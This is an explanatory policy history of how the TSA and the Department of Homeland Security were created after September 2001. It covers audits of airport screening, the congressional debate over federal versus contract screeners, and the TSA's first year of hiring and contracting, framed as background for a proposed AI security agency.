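# The creation of the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security after September 2001, and what it suggests for an AI security agency

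## Airport security before the attacks, and the two laws that followed

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is the US federal agency that checks passengers and their bags at airports. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), a cabinet department whose other duties include border control, disaster relief and the Coast Guard. Neither body existed on 11 September 2001, when 19 al Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners, flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and crashed the fourth in a Pennsylvania field. Within ten weeks Congress created the TSA through the Aviation and Transportation Security Act (ATSA). A year later it combined 22 existing agencies into DHS through the Homeland Security Act. In 2026 Congress and the White House have several proposals for a federal AI security body to consider, and the laws of 2001 and 2002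 show what can happen when the government makes such a choice after an attack instead of before one.

### Who did the screening

Before the attacks, airlines were responsible for screening passengers. In 1973, after a run of hijackings, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, ordered them to check everyone who boarded and every carry-on bag. Most airlines hired security firms to do it. According to *Aviation Security* (2000), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, almost 100 such firms employed about 18,000 screeners. They checked more than 2 million people a day for weapons and explosives. New screeners needed 12 hours of classroom training and 40 hours of training on the job.

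The FAA wrote the standards, approved each airline's security program and sent agents disguised as passengers to test the checkpoints. If a screener missed a standard test object, such as a gun, the FAA could fine the airline up to $11,000. It also ran tests with simulated bombs, which are harder to spot, but treated those tests as training and issued no fines for misses. State or local governments ran the airports, which were responsible for the doors, the perimeter and the police but had no authority over the checkpoints.

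Two weeks after the attacks, Kenneth Mead, the Transportation Department's inspector general, told a Senate committee in *Actions Needed to Improve Aviation Security* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airlines and the airports all had priorities other than security, in some cases commercial ones. The FAA was responsible for promoting the industry as well as regulating it, and airlines got no visible return from paying screeners more.

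### What the auditors had found

GAO could publish only old figures on how often screeners missed test objects, because the FAA had treated its test results as sensitive since 1997. Screeners missed 13 percent of test objects in 1978, which the FAA and the industry then called "significant and alarming", and 20 percent in 1987. *Aviation Security Technologies and Procedures* (Morgan, 2001), a briefing for Congress from six weeks after the attacks, reports that screeners missed still more in the 1990s and did worse as the tests grew more realistic.

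GAO mainly blamed turnover, which averaged 126 percent at 19 large airports in the year to April 1999. It ranged from 37 percent at Honolulu and 53 percent at Kennedy in New York to 375 percent at Atlanta and 416 percent at St. Louis. At one airport that the auditors visited, firms had trained 993 screeners over about a year and still employed 142 of them at the end. Starting pay at many of the largest airports was $6 an hour or less, and at some it was the minimum wage of $5.15. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 while a fast-food restaurant in the same building offered $7. A task force of the FAA and the industry had already named turnover, pay and training as the causes in 1979.

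GAO also found that the FAA had reported progress that had not happened. The agency measured its goal for detecting objects in carry-on bags with a single rate that combined guns and simulated bombs. In fiscal 1999 screeners did worse on both, but the combined rate rose because FAA agents had run more of the easy tests and fewer of the hard ones. The real rates are secret, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. If screeners catch 80 percent of guns and 40 percent of bombs in equal numbers of tests, the combined rate is 60 percent. If they catch 75 percent of guns and 35 percent of bombs the next year, but four in five tests use guns, the combined rate rises to 67 percent. GAO asked for separate goals, and the FAA declined.

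Congress had already ordered a remedy in a 1996 law that told the FAA to certify screening companies, which would have let it shut out the bad ones. Like other US agencies, the FAA usually had to publish a draft rule and consider public replies before adopting it, a process called notice and comment. It published a first notice in March 1997, withdrew it in May 1998 because it had no reliable way to measure screeners' performance, and published a new proposal in January 2000. The measurements were to come from software that inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reacts. The FAA did not expect to have the software at every airport until the end of fiscal 2003. Congress lost patience and set a deadline of 31 May 2001 for the final rule, which the FAA missed. According to Mead, the agency was ready to issue the rule in the week of 10 September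 2001. The Department of Transportation then held it back for review.

Screening looked better in the five countries GAO visited (Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom). Turnover was about 50 percent a year or less in all of them. Most paid their screeners more (Belgium the equivalent of about $14 an hour) and trained them for longer. In a joint test with the FAA, one country's screeners found more than twice as many objects as American screeners did. Many of the foreign screeners also worked for private firms, but those firms answered to the government or the airport instead of an airline. Both sides of the later argument in Congress could cite these findings. GAO had no other performance data from the five countries, could not say which of the differences mattered, and did not recommend copying any of them.

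The Transportation Department's inspector general had reported on other parts of the system three months earlier, in a memo of 23 March 2000. (The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, written in December 2001, dates the memo to March 2001, apparently by mistake.) The memo and its attached testimony, *Aviation Security* (Stefani, 2000), described expensive machines that were barely used. The FAA had bought scanners that search checked bags for explosives and can each handle 225 bags an hour, but in the last quarter of 1999, 44 of the 75 in use averaged fewer than 225 bags a day. Their operators were out of practice, and in tests they often cleared a bag without a search after the machine had raised an alarm.

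Stefani's auditors also reviewed personnel files at six airports and found no evidence of a complete background check for 35 percent of the employees, all of whom held passes to secure areas. At eight airports, the auditors tried to get into secure areas and succeeded in 117 of 173 attempts, or 68 percent. Twelve times, they were seated on an aircraft and ready for departure when the test ended. The FAA ran its own tests and announced "strikingly" different results, but the inspector general's staff reviewed the data and found that the FAA's agents had got in 56 percent of the time. Repeated testing then helped bring the rate down to 32 percent by February 2000.

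Some of the firms were dishonest as well as cheap. Mead cited Argenbright, a contractor that paid a $1 million fine and $350,000 in restitution in October 2000 after failing to check the backgrounds of checkpoint screeners in Philadelphia.

The weaknesses were on the public record, but they were not a priority in Washington. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2001) covers the half-year to March 2001, when the office testified before Congress seven times. The listed subjects included flight delays, customer service and Amtrak, but not aviation security. No one had hijacked or bombed a US airliner in over a decade, and many officials took that as proof that the checkpoints worked.

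### What happened at the checkpoints

The 9/11 Commission (2004), the national inquiry into the attacks, heard its staff's first account of the checkpoints at a hearing on 27 January 2004. The statement, *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, offers initial findings, and its most important claim about weapons is an inference. Readers can still use it to distinguish the screeners' mistakes from what the rules allowed.

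FAA guidelines barred knives with blades of 4 inches or longer but allowed shorter ones on board. A Los Angeles Times story from the week of the attacks, *FAA’s exception for knives puzzling to some*, traces that limit to 1972 and notes that knives had hardly come up in reports criticizing aviation security. For items less obvious than a gun or a large knife, the FAA told airlines to use common sense. The airlines' trade associations interpreted that instruction in a checkpoint guide, which the FAA approved. The guide barred box cutters from the cabin but allowed "pocket utility knives", and it didn't explain how screeners should tell them apart. The Commission's staff thought this arrangement let both the agency and the industry deny responsibility for an unpopular decision.

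All 19 hijackers passed through airport security. Of the airports involved, only Dulles, outside Washington, filmed its checkpoints, so the detailed evidence concerns American Airlines Flight 77, which struck the Pentagon. Majed Moqed set off two metal detectors, and a screener checked him with a hand-held detector before letting him pass. Nawaf al Hazmi also set off both, and screeners checked him by hand and tested his shoulder bag for traces of explosives before letting him pass. Nobody knows what the two men were carrying. The staff's "best working hypothesis" was that a number of the hijackers carried utility or pocket knives of the permitted size. Hijackers had bought at least two such knives, and investigators did not find them among the belongings left behind. The guidelines required screeners to return any knife of the permitted size that they found.

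If the hypothesis is right, better-paid and better-trained screeners who followed every rule would probably not have stopped the plot. The staff believed that the hijackers had rehearsed a method meant to work at any checkpoint and "did not count on a sloppy screener". If some of the hijackers carried box cutters, which the guide barred, then screeners did fail. According to the Congressional Research Service's (2004) summary of its aviation findings, the Commission's final report identified both lax checkpoint screening and the permissive rules on small knives as faults.

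The other defenses had failed before anyone reached a metal detector, or had nothing to offer after it:

- The FAA's list of people whom airlines had to bar or search held fewer than 20 names, against tens of thousands on a State Department watch list. Two of the hijackers were on the State Department's list, and nobody had passed their names to the FAA.
- A computer program picked out risky passengers from their ticket data. It, or the check-in staff's doubts about identity papers, flagged all five hijackers of Flight 77, and the program flagged three of the five on Flight 11 and one on Flight 93. The only consequence was extra care with checked bags, because the FAA had designed the program against bombers who did not mean to die. Some of those flagged had checked no bags at all.
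- Air marshals flew almost only on international routes, cockpit doors were easy to get through, and airlines had trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers so as to get the aircraft down safely.

The FAA had considered the possibility of suicide hijacking as early as March 1998, but in presentations to airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001 it discounted the danger because no group was known to be considering such an attack. Changing who employed the checkpoint screeners would not have fixed this failure of intelligence and imagination. The rule on knives was easier to fix. Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta ended the exception for small blades by directive on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks, without new legislation.

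### From the attack to the new department

The larger changes required legislation, which came in two stages. President George W. Bush first created a White House office under Tom Ridge, then governor of Pennsylvania. Ridge was a coordinator, an official who aligns the work of agencies without commanding their staff or budgets. Congress took up airport screening. In the Senate, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, one of the senators who had asked GAO for its audit, introduced a bill to federalize screening, that is, make it the work of federal employees. The House passed a different bill, from Don Young of Alaska, and a conference committee, in which members of both chambers negotiate one text, produced ATSA. The Department of Homeland Security came later, after Bush changed his mind about needing one. The table counts days from the attack.

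| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 September 2001 | Al Qaeda hijackers seize four airliners |
| 9 | 20 September 2001 | Bush announces the White House Office of Homeland Security |
| 30 | 11 October 2001 | The Senate passes its aviation security bill, 100 to 0 |
| 51 | 1 November 2001 | The House passes its own version |
| 69 | 19 November 2001 | Bush signs ATSA, which creates the TSA |
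| 268 | 6 June 2002 | Bush proposes a department of homeland security |
| 440 | 25 November 2002 | Bush signs the Homeland Security Act |
| 536 | 1 March 2003 | DHS takes over most of its agencies, the TSA among them |
| 868 | 27 January 2004 | The 9/11 Commission hears its staff's initial findings on the checkpoints |
| 1,045 | 22 July 2004 | The Commission publishes its final report |

The Commission's account therefore came too late for either law. When Congress voted on screening, it had the audits, which dealt with the screeners' pay, their turnover, and the guns and mock bombs they missed. It was still unsettled how the hijackers had got their weapons aboard. In a briefing dated six days before the House vote, Morgan told members that the hijackers had "smuggled" their knives onto the planes, which suggests a lapse at the checkpoint rather than a rule that allowed small blades. So it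 is not surprising that the main dispute was over the status of the screeners. The Congressional Research Service called it the hardest issue the conference committee had to resolve.

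## Federal employees or supervised contractors: the argument and the compromise on screeners

Both bills took screening away from the airlines. The Senate's bill made the screeners federal employees. The House's bill put uniformed federal supervisors over them and left open whether the screeners would work for the government or a contractor, though the Congressional Research Service noted that most of the bill's supporters wanted contractors. The two sides agreed that the old system had failed but disagreed about why. If screeners missed weapons because private firms employed them, only federal employment would help, but a more demanding customer might be enough if the cause was that those firms worked for airlines that wanted a low price.

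The audits of 2000 and 2001 were consistent with both the case for federal employees and the case for supervised contractors. Federal employment could raise pay and reduce turnover, but so could a contract that set decent wages. Neither remedy had been tried in the United States, so Congress had no domestic results to consult.

### The case for federal employees

Hollings, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that Congress had already tried supervising contractors. His speech of 16 November, when he presented the final bill, is in the Congressional Record's *Afghan Women and Children Relief Act of 2001* (2001), a page named after an unrelated item from earlier that day. He said that security lapses had persisted through all the commissions, hearings, new standards, extra training and extra tests that had followed air disasters since the late 1980s. He told the Senate that Logan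 Airport in Boston had suspended a screening contractor that same day because a screener had fallen asleep. Nobody knew how many people had walked through while the screener slept, so everyone had to leave the planes and go through security again.

This was a serious objection to the House bill, which offered more standards, more training and more oversight. Supporters of federal screeners doubted that putting federal supervisors over the same kind of workforce would change enough. In the House debate, as the Congressional Record shows, a member from San Diego complained that screeners there got the minimum wage and two days of training, and that almost 200 percent of them left each year. (The two days evidently left out training on the job.)

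The same member said that the country would not contract out the defense of its border. John McCain, an Arizona Republican who worked on the Senate bill with Hollings, similarly argued that federal employees should do the screening because law enforcement is a proper function of the federal government. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because screeners search people for weapons but do not arrest anyone. Both bills posted police or other armed officers at the checkpoints to make arrests. A member could therefore accept that law enforcement belongs to the government and still think that contractors could do the screening.

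McCain also appealed to public confidence, saying that many Americans refused to fly because they did not feel safe and that the economy would continue to suffer until they returned. Hollings called the final measure "an airline stimulus bill" as well as a security measure, according to Government Executive's *Congress passes bill federalizing airport security*. This argument could hold even if federal screeners found no more weapons, as long as passengers believed they would. Replacing the contractors was clearly more likely to convince passengers than promising to supervise the contractors more closely.

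Hollings pointed to El Al, the Israeli airline, as a model. By his account it had gone 30 years without a hijacking, while Europe had had 20 in eight years. That comparison is between one airline and a whole continent, and it doesn't adjust for the number of flights. Most of the practices he praised also concerned parts of security other than screeners. El Al's pilots kept the cockpit door shut whatever happened in the cabin, its staff checked passengers a second time at boarding, and it vetted everyone who worked on the tarmac. An airport could copy all of this whether its screeners worked for the government or a contractor.

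### The case for supervised contractors

President Bush and the House Republican leadership backed Young's bill. Their most practical argument was about the time needed to switch to federal screeners, since the government would have to recruit, vet and train a national workforce while the checkpoints stayed open. The Los Angeles Times' *Aviation Security Bill Clears U.S. Senate* reported that a White House spokesman expressed "serious concerns" about the transition after the Senate vote. Critics of the Senate plan called building this workforce an enormous undertaking and thought strict control of contractors would be easier to arrange.

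Under the House bill, the standards in the FAA's long-delayed proposal for certifying screening companies would have taken effect within 30 days of signing, and the final rule would have followed within six months, according to the negotiators' comparison of the two bills in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on S. 1447, Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001). The bill would also have let the new agency set minimum pay, required common uniforms and allowed a federal supervisor to order the dismissal of any screener. *Congress Divided over Aviation Security* (Zwaniecki, 2001) reported that contract workers would have become deputized federal agents without the power to arrest. Young called the bill the Airport Security Federalization Act, although it did not require the government to employ any screeners below the rank of supervisor.

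Supporters of the House bill could answer Hollings that Congress had never tried this kind of supervision. The FAA had fined the airlines, and the airlines had hired the screening firms. Under the bill, the government would choose the firms, write the terms and have its own people at the checkpoint. Supporters could also cite GAO's comparison, in which many of the foreign screeners worked for private firms, though Hollings complained of people "hollering about the European model".

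On cost, the FAA estimated that federal screening would take 28,000 full-time posts and roughly $1.8 billion a year. That is about $64,000 a post, while a screener on $6 an hour earned about $12,500 a year. The figures are not directly comparable, because a post costs more than its wages and the FAA was planning for many more people than the 18,000 or so screeners GAO had counted before the attacks. But part of the gap came from the low pay that both sides blamed for the turnover. A contractor who paid enough to keep good screeners would also have cost more, so private employment would have saved less than the comparison suggests.

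Critics also said that managers needed more freedom to discipline and dismiss screeners than civil service law would allow, and that a federal screening force might become as ineffective as the contractors while costing much more. The worry about dismissal was reasonable for ordinary federal jobs, but it applied less to the Senate bill, which let the Attorney General hire, dismiss and pay screeners as he thought necessary, regardless of other laws. Hollings and his allies had in effect already conceded the point, and the final law kept their concession.

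### Justice or Transportation

The Senate and the House also disagreed about which department should run the system. Under the Senate's text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Aviation Security Act* (2001), the Attorney General would have hired, trained and managed the screeners. A new deputy secretary at the Transportation Department would have directed the rest of aviation security. The air marshals would have stayed with Transportation but followed the Attorney General's guidelines.

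This followed from the view that screening is law enforcement. It also reflected distrust of the Transportation Department, where the FAA had been both promoting and policing air travel. Hollings said that in one of the negotiations the Secretary, evidently Norman Mineta, had warned that strict security at Anchorage would drive airlines to Vancouver. Hollings took the remark as proof of a mindset that put business before safety.

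The House bill gave all the security work to one new agency, the TSA, inside the Transportation Department. The under secretary in charge of it would be responsible for security on railways, roads and ships as well as in aviation. The House had the stronger argument on unity of command. The Senate condemned the "existing fragmentation of responsibility" for aviation security in its own findings, yet its bill divided the work between two departments and left part of it with the FAA.

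The conference committee chose the House's agency. The airlines were pleased, and Carol Hallett, who led their trade association, welcomed Transportation's primary role (PBS NewsHour, *Congress Sends Aviation Security Bill to President*, 2001). Her approval is unlikely to have reassured anyone who thought the department too close to the industry, but the final law did include some protection against that. The under secretary could not own stock or bonds in a transportation or security business, needed Senate confirmation and served a five-year term, long enough to outlast the President who made the appointment or at least to run into his next term. The arrangement lasted a little over 15 months, until the TSA moved to DHS.

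### The votes

The Senate voted 100 to 0 for the bill on 11 October, but that unity did not last. According to Hollings, the White House had let senators know that Bush would sign the bill, then backed Tom DeLay, the House Republican whip, who opposed it. Hollings said some senators also changed their position.

The decisive House vote came on 1 November, when James Oberstar of Minnesota, the senior Democrat on the Transportation Committee, offered the Senate's text as a substitute for Young's bill. If the House had adopted it, the bill would have gone straight to the President, as PBS NewsHour (2001) pointed out. The substitute failed by 214 to 218, according to Voteview's roll-call database (*107th Congress > House > Vote 419*, 2001), and would have passed if three opponents had switched sides.

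The House then passed Young's bill by 286 to 139. That margin is weak evidence of support for contractors. The Los Angeles Times' *House Passes GOP-Backed Air Security Bill* attributed it to Democrats who did not want to vote against airline security, and the four-vote margin on the substitute is a better measure of opinion in the House. The Congressional Record also shows some opposition from the other direction, with Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, opposing Young's bill in the debate.

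Negotiators took two weeks to settle the differences between the chambers, which Bush called small. Hollings and Trent Lott, the Senate Republican leader, helped broker the deal with House Republicans, and committee staff worked through the last night to finish the text. On 16 November the Senate approved it without dissent and the House by 410 to 9. At most nine of the 218 House members who had rejected federal screeners two weeks earlier voted against the final text.

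The approach of Thanksgiving, one of the busiest times of the year for air travel, helps to explain the change. The holiday was six days away, and McCain was already complaining that Congress had taken too long. House Republicans had also won a concession. *House Approves Airline Security Package* (2001), a statement from the office of Rep. David Dreier, the Republican chairman of the House Rules Committee, described the deal as immediate federal screening with an option to return to private screeners after three years. McCain estimated that the Senate side had got about 95 percent of what it wanted.

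Part of the remaining 5 percent was about lawsuits. The House bill had limited liability for the attacks, and the final law capped the liability of aircraft makers, airports and those with a property interest in the World Trade Center at the level of their insurance. McCain objected that Congress should have held hearings on the whole question, and he blamed lobbyists and campaign money for the result. The cap did not cover airport security companies, unless they were airlines or airports themselves.

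### Which parts came from which bill

The agency in the final law came from the House bill and the workforce from the Senate bill.

| Issue | Senate bill | House bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | Federal employees, with state or local police possible at small airports | Anyone acceptable to the head of the TSA, under federal supervisors | Federal employees, except at pilot and opt-out airports |
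| Who runs screening | The Attorney General | The TSA, in the Transportation Department | The TSA, in the Transportation Department |
| Screener training | 40 hours in class and 60 on the job | Standards from the FAA's proposed rule at first | 40 hours in class and 60 on the job |
| Rules without notice and comment | Cockpit security | Any urgent security rule | Any urgent security rule |
| Screening of all checked bags | Within 9 months | By 31 December 2003 | Within 60 days by some method, by machine by 31 December 2002 |
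| Passenger fee | $2.50 per boarding | Up to $2.50 per one-way trip | Up to $2.50 per boarding and $5 per one-way trip |

Neither chamber had proposed this combination. The Senate wanted a large federal workforce, hired by the existing Justice Department. The House wanted a new agency that could rely on companies that already had screeners. The compromise required a new agency to hire the whole workforce itself. Members had argued at length about how hard it would be to build a federal workforce, yet their compromise gave the agency less to start with than either chamber's plan.

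Both bills also contained measures that addressed the hijackers' methods more directly and did not depend on who employed the screeners. These were much less contentious in conference. The final law required strong, locked cockpit doors, put air marshals on every flight the government judged high-risk, and ordered new training for crews on dealing with hijackers. When the computer program flagged a passenger, the law now required adequate screening of the passenger and their carry-on bags, as well as any checked bags.

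### One year to replace the screeners

To keep checkpoints open while the TSA recruited, Congress let the agency take over the airlines' contracts with screening firms. The TSA had three months to assume the FAA's security duties, and 90 days to reach agreements with the airlines to transfer the contracts. An agreement could run for 180 days, with one 90-day extension. Including the 90 days for reaching agreements, these periods total 360 days, just short of the one-year deadline for federal screeners. Airlines could also give the government their screening equipment at no charge. The Transportation Secretary could act before the under secretary took office, whereas under the House bill nothing would have changed until someone had the job.

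So for most of the first year, screening would work much like the House plan, with private screeners under federal control. The contracts gave the TSA time and meant the airlines were no longer the screening companies' customers, but they left the same people at the checkpoints.

By 19 November 2002 the TSA had to have enough federal screeners, managers and law enforcement officers at every airport that required screening, and to certify to Congress that it did. This was the most demanding of the law's deadlines. Congress had waited a long time for the FAA's rule on screening companies, so it had reason to write deadlines into the law. Here are the main ones, counted from the law's signing on 19 November 2001.

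| Deadline | What the law required |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2001 | Hiring standards for screeners |
| 18 January 2002 | A training plan, guidance on crew training and some form of screening for every checked bag |
| 19 February 2002 | Transfer of aviation security from the FAA to the TSA |
| 19 November 2002 | Federal screeners at all airports, and certification to Congress |
| 31 December 2002 | Enough explosive detection systems to scan every checked bag |

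The hiring standards targeted the weaknesses the auditors had found. Screeners had to be US citizens, pass a background check and a selection test, and have a high school diploma, its equivalent or enough relevant experience. They had to read, speak and write English well enough to follow instructions and question passengers. Classroom training more than tripled and on-the-job training grew by half, with an exam at the end. Screeners who failed a test at the checkpoint needed further training before returning to that task, and those who failed the annual review could not stay in the job.

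These requirements also made the deadline harder to meet. Many existing screeners might not qualify, so the TSA could not simply move them all to the federal payroll. Citizenship was the clearest obstacle, because training could not make up for the lack of it.

### Federal jobs without the usual protections

The conference committee answered the Republican objection about dismissal by giving the TSA personnel flexibility, the authority to hire, pay, discipline and bargain with staff outside ordinary civil service rules. The under secretary could appoint, discipline and dismiss screeners and set their pay and conditions "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Uniformed TSA supervisors could order the removal of anyone who screened passengers or bags, including a contractor's employee. The TSA inherited the FAA's personnel system for its other staff and was allowed to change it.

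The law barred screeners from striking, whether they worked for the government or a contractor. Both bills had contained this ban. A walkout at a few large airports could have stopped much of the country's air traffic.

The negotiators wanted limits on this freedom, but they put most of them in their explanatory statement instead of the law's section on screeners. They wrote that screeners should have federal health insurance, life insurance, retirement benefits and workers' compensation, and that they needed whistleblower protection so that they could report security problems without fear. They also wrote that dismissal was for screeners who could not do the work adequately, a condition that the section itself does not set. A screener would have had a much weaker claim based on the statement than on the text of a law.

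Congress created an odd kind of federal job, with better pay and training but very little job security. It was trying to satisfy both supporters of the Senate bill, who had promised a professional workforce that would stay, and opponents, who had asked for workers managers could remove quickly. In November 2001, nobody could know whether good recruits would stay on those terms.

### Every checked bag

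Hollings told the Senate that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, less than 5 percent of baggage was screened. The law gave the TSA 60 days to start screening every checked bag. The law could set this deadline only by allowing weaker methods at first. The preferred method was an explosive detection system, a machine that automatically scans checked bags for explosives. Where an airport had none, staff could search bags by hand, use dogs in combination with other means, or match bags to passengers, so that no bag flew unless its owner did.

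Bag matching was the cheapest way to meet the 60-day deadline, but it was also the least useful against attackers willing to die, as the 19 hijackers had been. It works only against a bomber who checks a bag and doesn't board the flight. The rule therefore addressed that threat quickly but left flights exposed to suicide bombers, the more worrying threat, until the machines arrived.

Congress gave every airport covered by the rule until 31 December 2002 to have enough machines to scan all checked bags. This deadline was about 13 months after the signing and a year earlier than the House bill's. The law also required the TSA to ensure that the machines were "fully utilized", in response to the inspector general's finding that many airports left theirs almost idle. If a machine was unavailable, staff had to screen the bags in some other way.

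Congress was less strict about freight, though a cargo plane can also be used as a weapon. The law set two deadlines within 14 months for passengers' bags, but it called for a system to secure cargo on all-cargo aircraft only "as soon as practicable."

### Rules without the usual delay

The final law kept the House's emergency procedure to avoid more delays like those that had held up the FAA's rule on screening companies. If the under secretary decided that a rule or security directive was needed immediately to protect transportation, he could issue it without notice and comment, without the Transportation Secretary's approval, and without any cost-benefit analysis that a law or executive order would otherwise require.

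As a check on this power, the law created a seven-member Transportation Security Oversight Board to review emergency rules after they were issued. Its members were the Secretaries of Transportation, Defense and the Treasury, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence, each of whom could send someone else, and two people chosen by the President, one from the National Security Council and one from the White House Office of Homeland Security. The board had 30 days to ratify or disapprove each rule.

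The board's review was a modest safeguard. A rule stayed in force unless the board disapproved it or the under secretary withdrew it. All seven board members came from the executive branch, and the Transportation Secretary, who was the under secretary's superior, chaired it. The House bill had included an advisory council of industry, labor, families and others, who might have pointed out the costs that a public comment period normally brings out, but the law's section on oversight set up only the board.

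The exemption applied only to urgent rules. For other rules, the under secretary had to consider whether the costs were excessive in relation to the added security, though he could skip estimating the number of lives saved and their monetary value if he found that unworkable. The FAA could also block a measure that might make an aircraft unsafe to fly, unless the Transportation Secretary overruled it. But the under secretary decided which rules were urgent, and in the months after an attack he could have argued that almost any rule was.

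### Who would pay

Before ATSA, airlines had little reason to pay for better screeners. The act moved most of the cost to passengers through a fee of up to $2.50 per boarding, capped at $5 per one-way trip. The House bill would have charged up to $2.50 for the whole trip, regardless of the number of flights. The cap helped people in remote places who have to change planes several times. Someone with three boardings on the way out paid $5 instead of $7.50.

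If the passenger fee fell short, the TSA could also charge the airlines. Their total payments could not exceed what they had spent on screening in 2000, and through fiscal 2004 the same limit applied to each airline separately. This kept airlines from profiting from the federal takeover but also protected them from the cost of the improvements. The TSA could impose the fees by publishing a notice, again without a comment period, and courts could not review its cost estimates.

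Fee revenue was tight from the start. At $2.50 a boarding, covering the FAA's $1.8 billion estimate for screeners would take 720 million paid boardings a year. After the law passed, estimates for everything in it, including air marshals and equipment, went as high as $5 billion, which would take 2 billion boardings. McCain warned the Senate that $2.50 might not be enough, while Hollings said the public had been willing to pay $25 or more per ticket. Congress authorized whatever further money the work might need through fiscal 2005, so taxes could cover what the fee did not.

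### The way back to private screeners

House Republicans had lost the vote on the workforce but secured two ways for airports to return to contractors. One was a pilot program at up to five airports, no more than one from each of five categories of security risk. It would begin a year after the signing and last two years. Airports had to apply, and the TSA chose among the applicants.

The pilot let Congress compare the two kinds of employer under similar rules, which it had not been able to do in 2001. Private screeners in the pilot had to meet the federal hiring standards, and federal supervisors oversaw them. Their employers had to pay them at least as much as federal screeners and match their benefits. Bad pay and lax oversight would therefore explain less of any difference in results than they had before the attacks. The pilot was still a weak experiment because it covered at most five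 airports, all of them volunteers. Good results could easily have come from how well those airports were run rather than from who employed the screeners.

The other route, the opt-out, let any airport return to private screeners under federal supervision, starting two years after the TSA certified that its own screeners were in place. That would be November 2004 if the TSA met its deadline. The same rules on pay, benefits and qualifications applied. Firms had to be American-owned if such firms were available, and the TSA could cancel the contract of any firm that repeatedly broke the rules.

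Those terms removed much of the case that supporters of contractors had made in the autumn. A firm that had to match federal pay and benefits could not save money on wages. Nor could it claim an advantage in dismissing bad staff, since the TSA could dismiss its own screeners almost at will. A firm could still compete on management, for example by recruiting faster or matching its shifts more closely to the flight schedule.

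Dreier's office had described the opt-out as an option for airports, but the law gave them only the right to apply, and provided that the TSA "may approve" an application. Before signing a contract, the agency also had to certify to Congress that the private firm would provide security at least equal to that of federal screeners, a judgment it did not have to make for the five pilot airports. The TSA would be deciding whether a competitor was as good as its own screeners.

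## Building the Transportation Security Administration against one-year deadlines

The TSA grew from 12 employees at its creation in November 2001 to about 66,000 thirteen months later. By then, federal screeners were checking passengers at more than 400 airports, and explosives-detection equipment was checking most airline luggage. The ceiling on the agency's main hiring contract had also risen more than sixfold, and many screeners had started work before anyone ruled on their fingerprint checks.

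One reading of that year is that hard deadlines forced a slow government to deliver. The FAA had not finished a rule on screening companies after more than four years, while the TSA replaced the companies within one year. Mead (2003), in *Aviation Security Costs, Transportation Security Administration*, told senators that the agency had met the November deadline for screeners and, "for the most part", the December deadline for baggage, even though it started with no staff to manage contracts or personnel. On this view, a slower schedule would have given the law's opponents time to weaken it.

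The opposite reading is that the deadlines caused waste and kept the TSA from using better methods. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005), the TSA generally based its decisions on the legislative deadlines rather than on detailed requirements and cost analyses. In October 2001, Morgan had reminded Congress of a 1999 National Research Council study, which found that officials in an earlier rush had installed security equipment without regard to the design of the whole system. The baggage scanners that sat almost idle in 1999 came from that period.

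A deadline alone does not explain the TSA's speed, because Congress had also set one for the FAA's rule and the FAA missed it. The TSA also had emergency powers, far more money and the attention of the whole government. Haste does not explain every overrun either, since some of the worst bills came from work that the agency could have supervised however fast it was moving.

### Borrowed managers

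The new agency relied at first on executives loaned by other departments and private companies. They formed "Go-Teams", each responsible for one of the law's requirements, and most teams reported to one or more of the original 12 employees. The teams' coordinators met regularly, but they had no overall plan for hiring screeners, redesigning checkpoints and buying machines. These tasks depended on one another, because nobody could work out how many screeners an airport needed without knowing what equipment it would have.

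In June 2002, with only about six months left to meet its deadlines, the TSA set up a central transition team under an executive on loan from private industry. The agency had already made its most expensive decisions. Many of the loaned managers had long experience in business but little or none in federal purchasing, and the executive leading the team hired a consulting firm to explain the government's rules to him.

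The TSA's most severe staff shortage was in contract management. In February 2002, the only contracting officer assigned to its hiring contract was also responsible for numerous other large contracts. By June the purchasing office had 13 people. Meanwhile, the agency had turned to contractors for almost everything. It hired NCS Pearson, a testing company, to recruit the screeners, Lockheed Martin to train them and rebuild the checkpoints, and Boeing to install the baggage machines. Congress had created the TSA largely to take screening away from contractors, but GAO later found that contracts accounted for 48 percent of the agency's budget in fiscal 2003.

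The TSA could get help from the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks what military suppliers charge and also works for other departments. Stefani (2002), in *Progress in Implementing Provisions of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act*, urged the TSA to reserve at least half of one percent of its contract money for oversight. That would have been about $10 million for the three big contracts, which could cost about $2 billion with options. The TSA did not bring in the defense auditors until August and September 2002, when most of the year had gone.

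### Paying the old screeners more

On 17 February 2002 the TSA took over the airlines' contracts with 74 screening companies. It used letter contracts, which let work continue while the two sides negotiate a price. Stefani's auditors compared the hourly rates three companies had charged the airlines with the rates they charged the government.

| Company | Screener's pay, before and after | Hourly bill, before and after |
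|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.25, then $11.00 | $11.11, then $19.81 |
| 2 | $10.00, then $14.00 | $14.91, then $28.00 |
| 3 | $6.90, then $10.13 | $9.83, then $19.39 |

The raises were meant to keep people working at the checkpoints when they knew their jobs would probably end by November. But higher pay accounts for only about a third of the increase in each bill. The rest went to the companies' overhead, and none of the companies gave the auditors evidence to justify it.

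Five months into the arrangement, the TSA had not received cost data from the companies or begun to negotiate prices. On visits to two airports and six contractors, Stefani's staff saw almost no one from the TSA checking the work. They watched one screener arrive at 1:53 and sign in as arriving at 1:00.

Mead estimated that six of the companies would charge the TSA about $305 million more by 19 November than they would have charged the airlines for the same hours. The agency had committed over $1 billion to the 74 contracts. By February 2003 the defense auditors had questioned more than $124 million of the nearly $620 million they had examined, and the TSA was withholding over $90 million from the largest firms.

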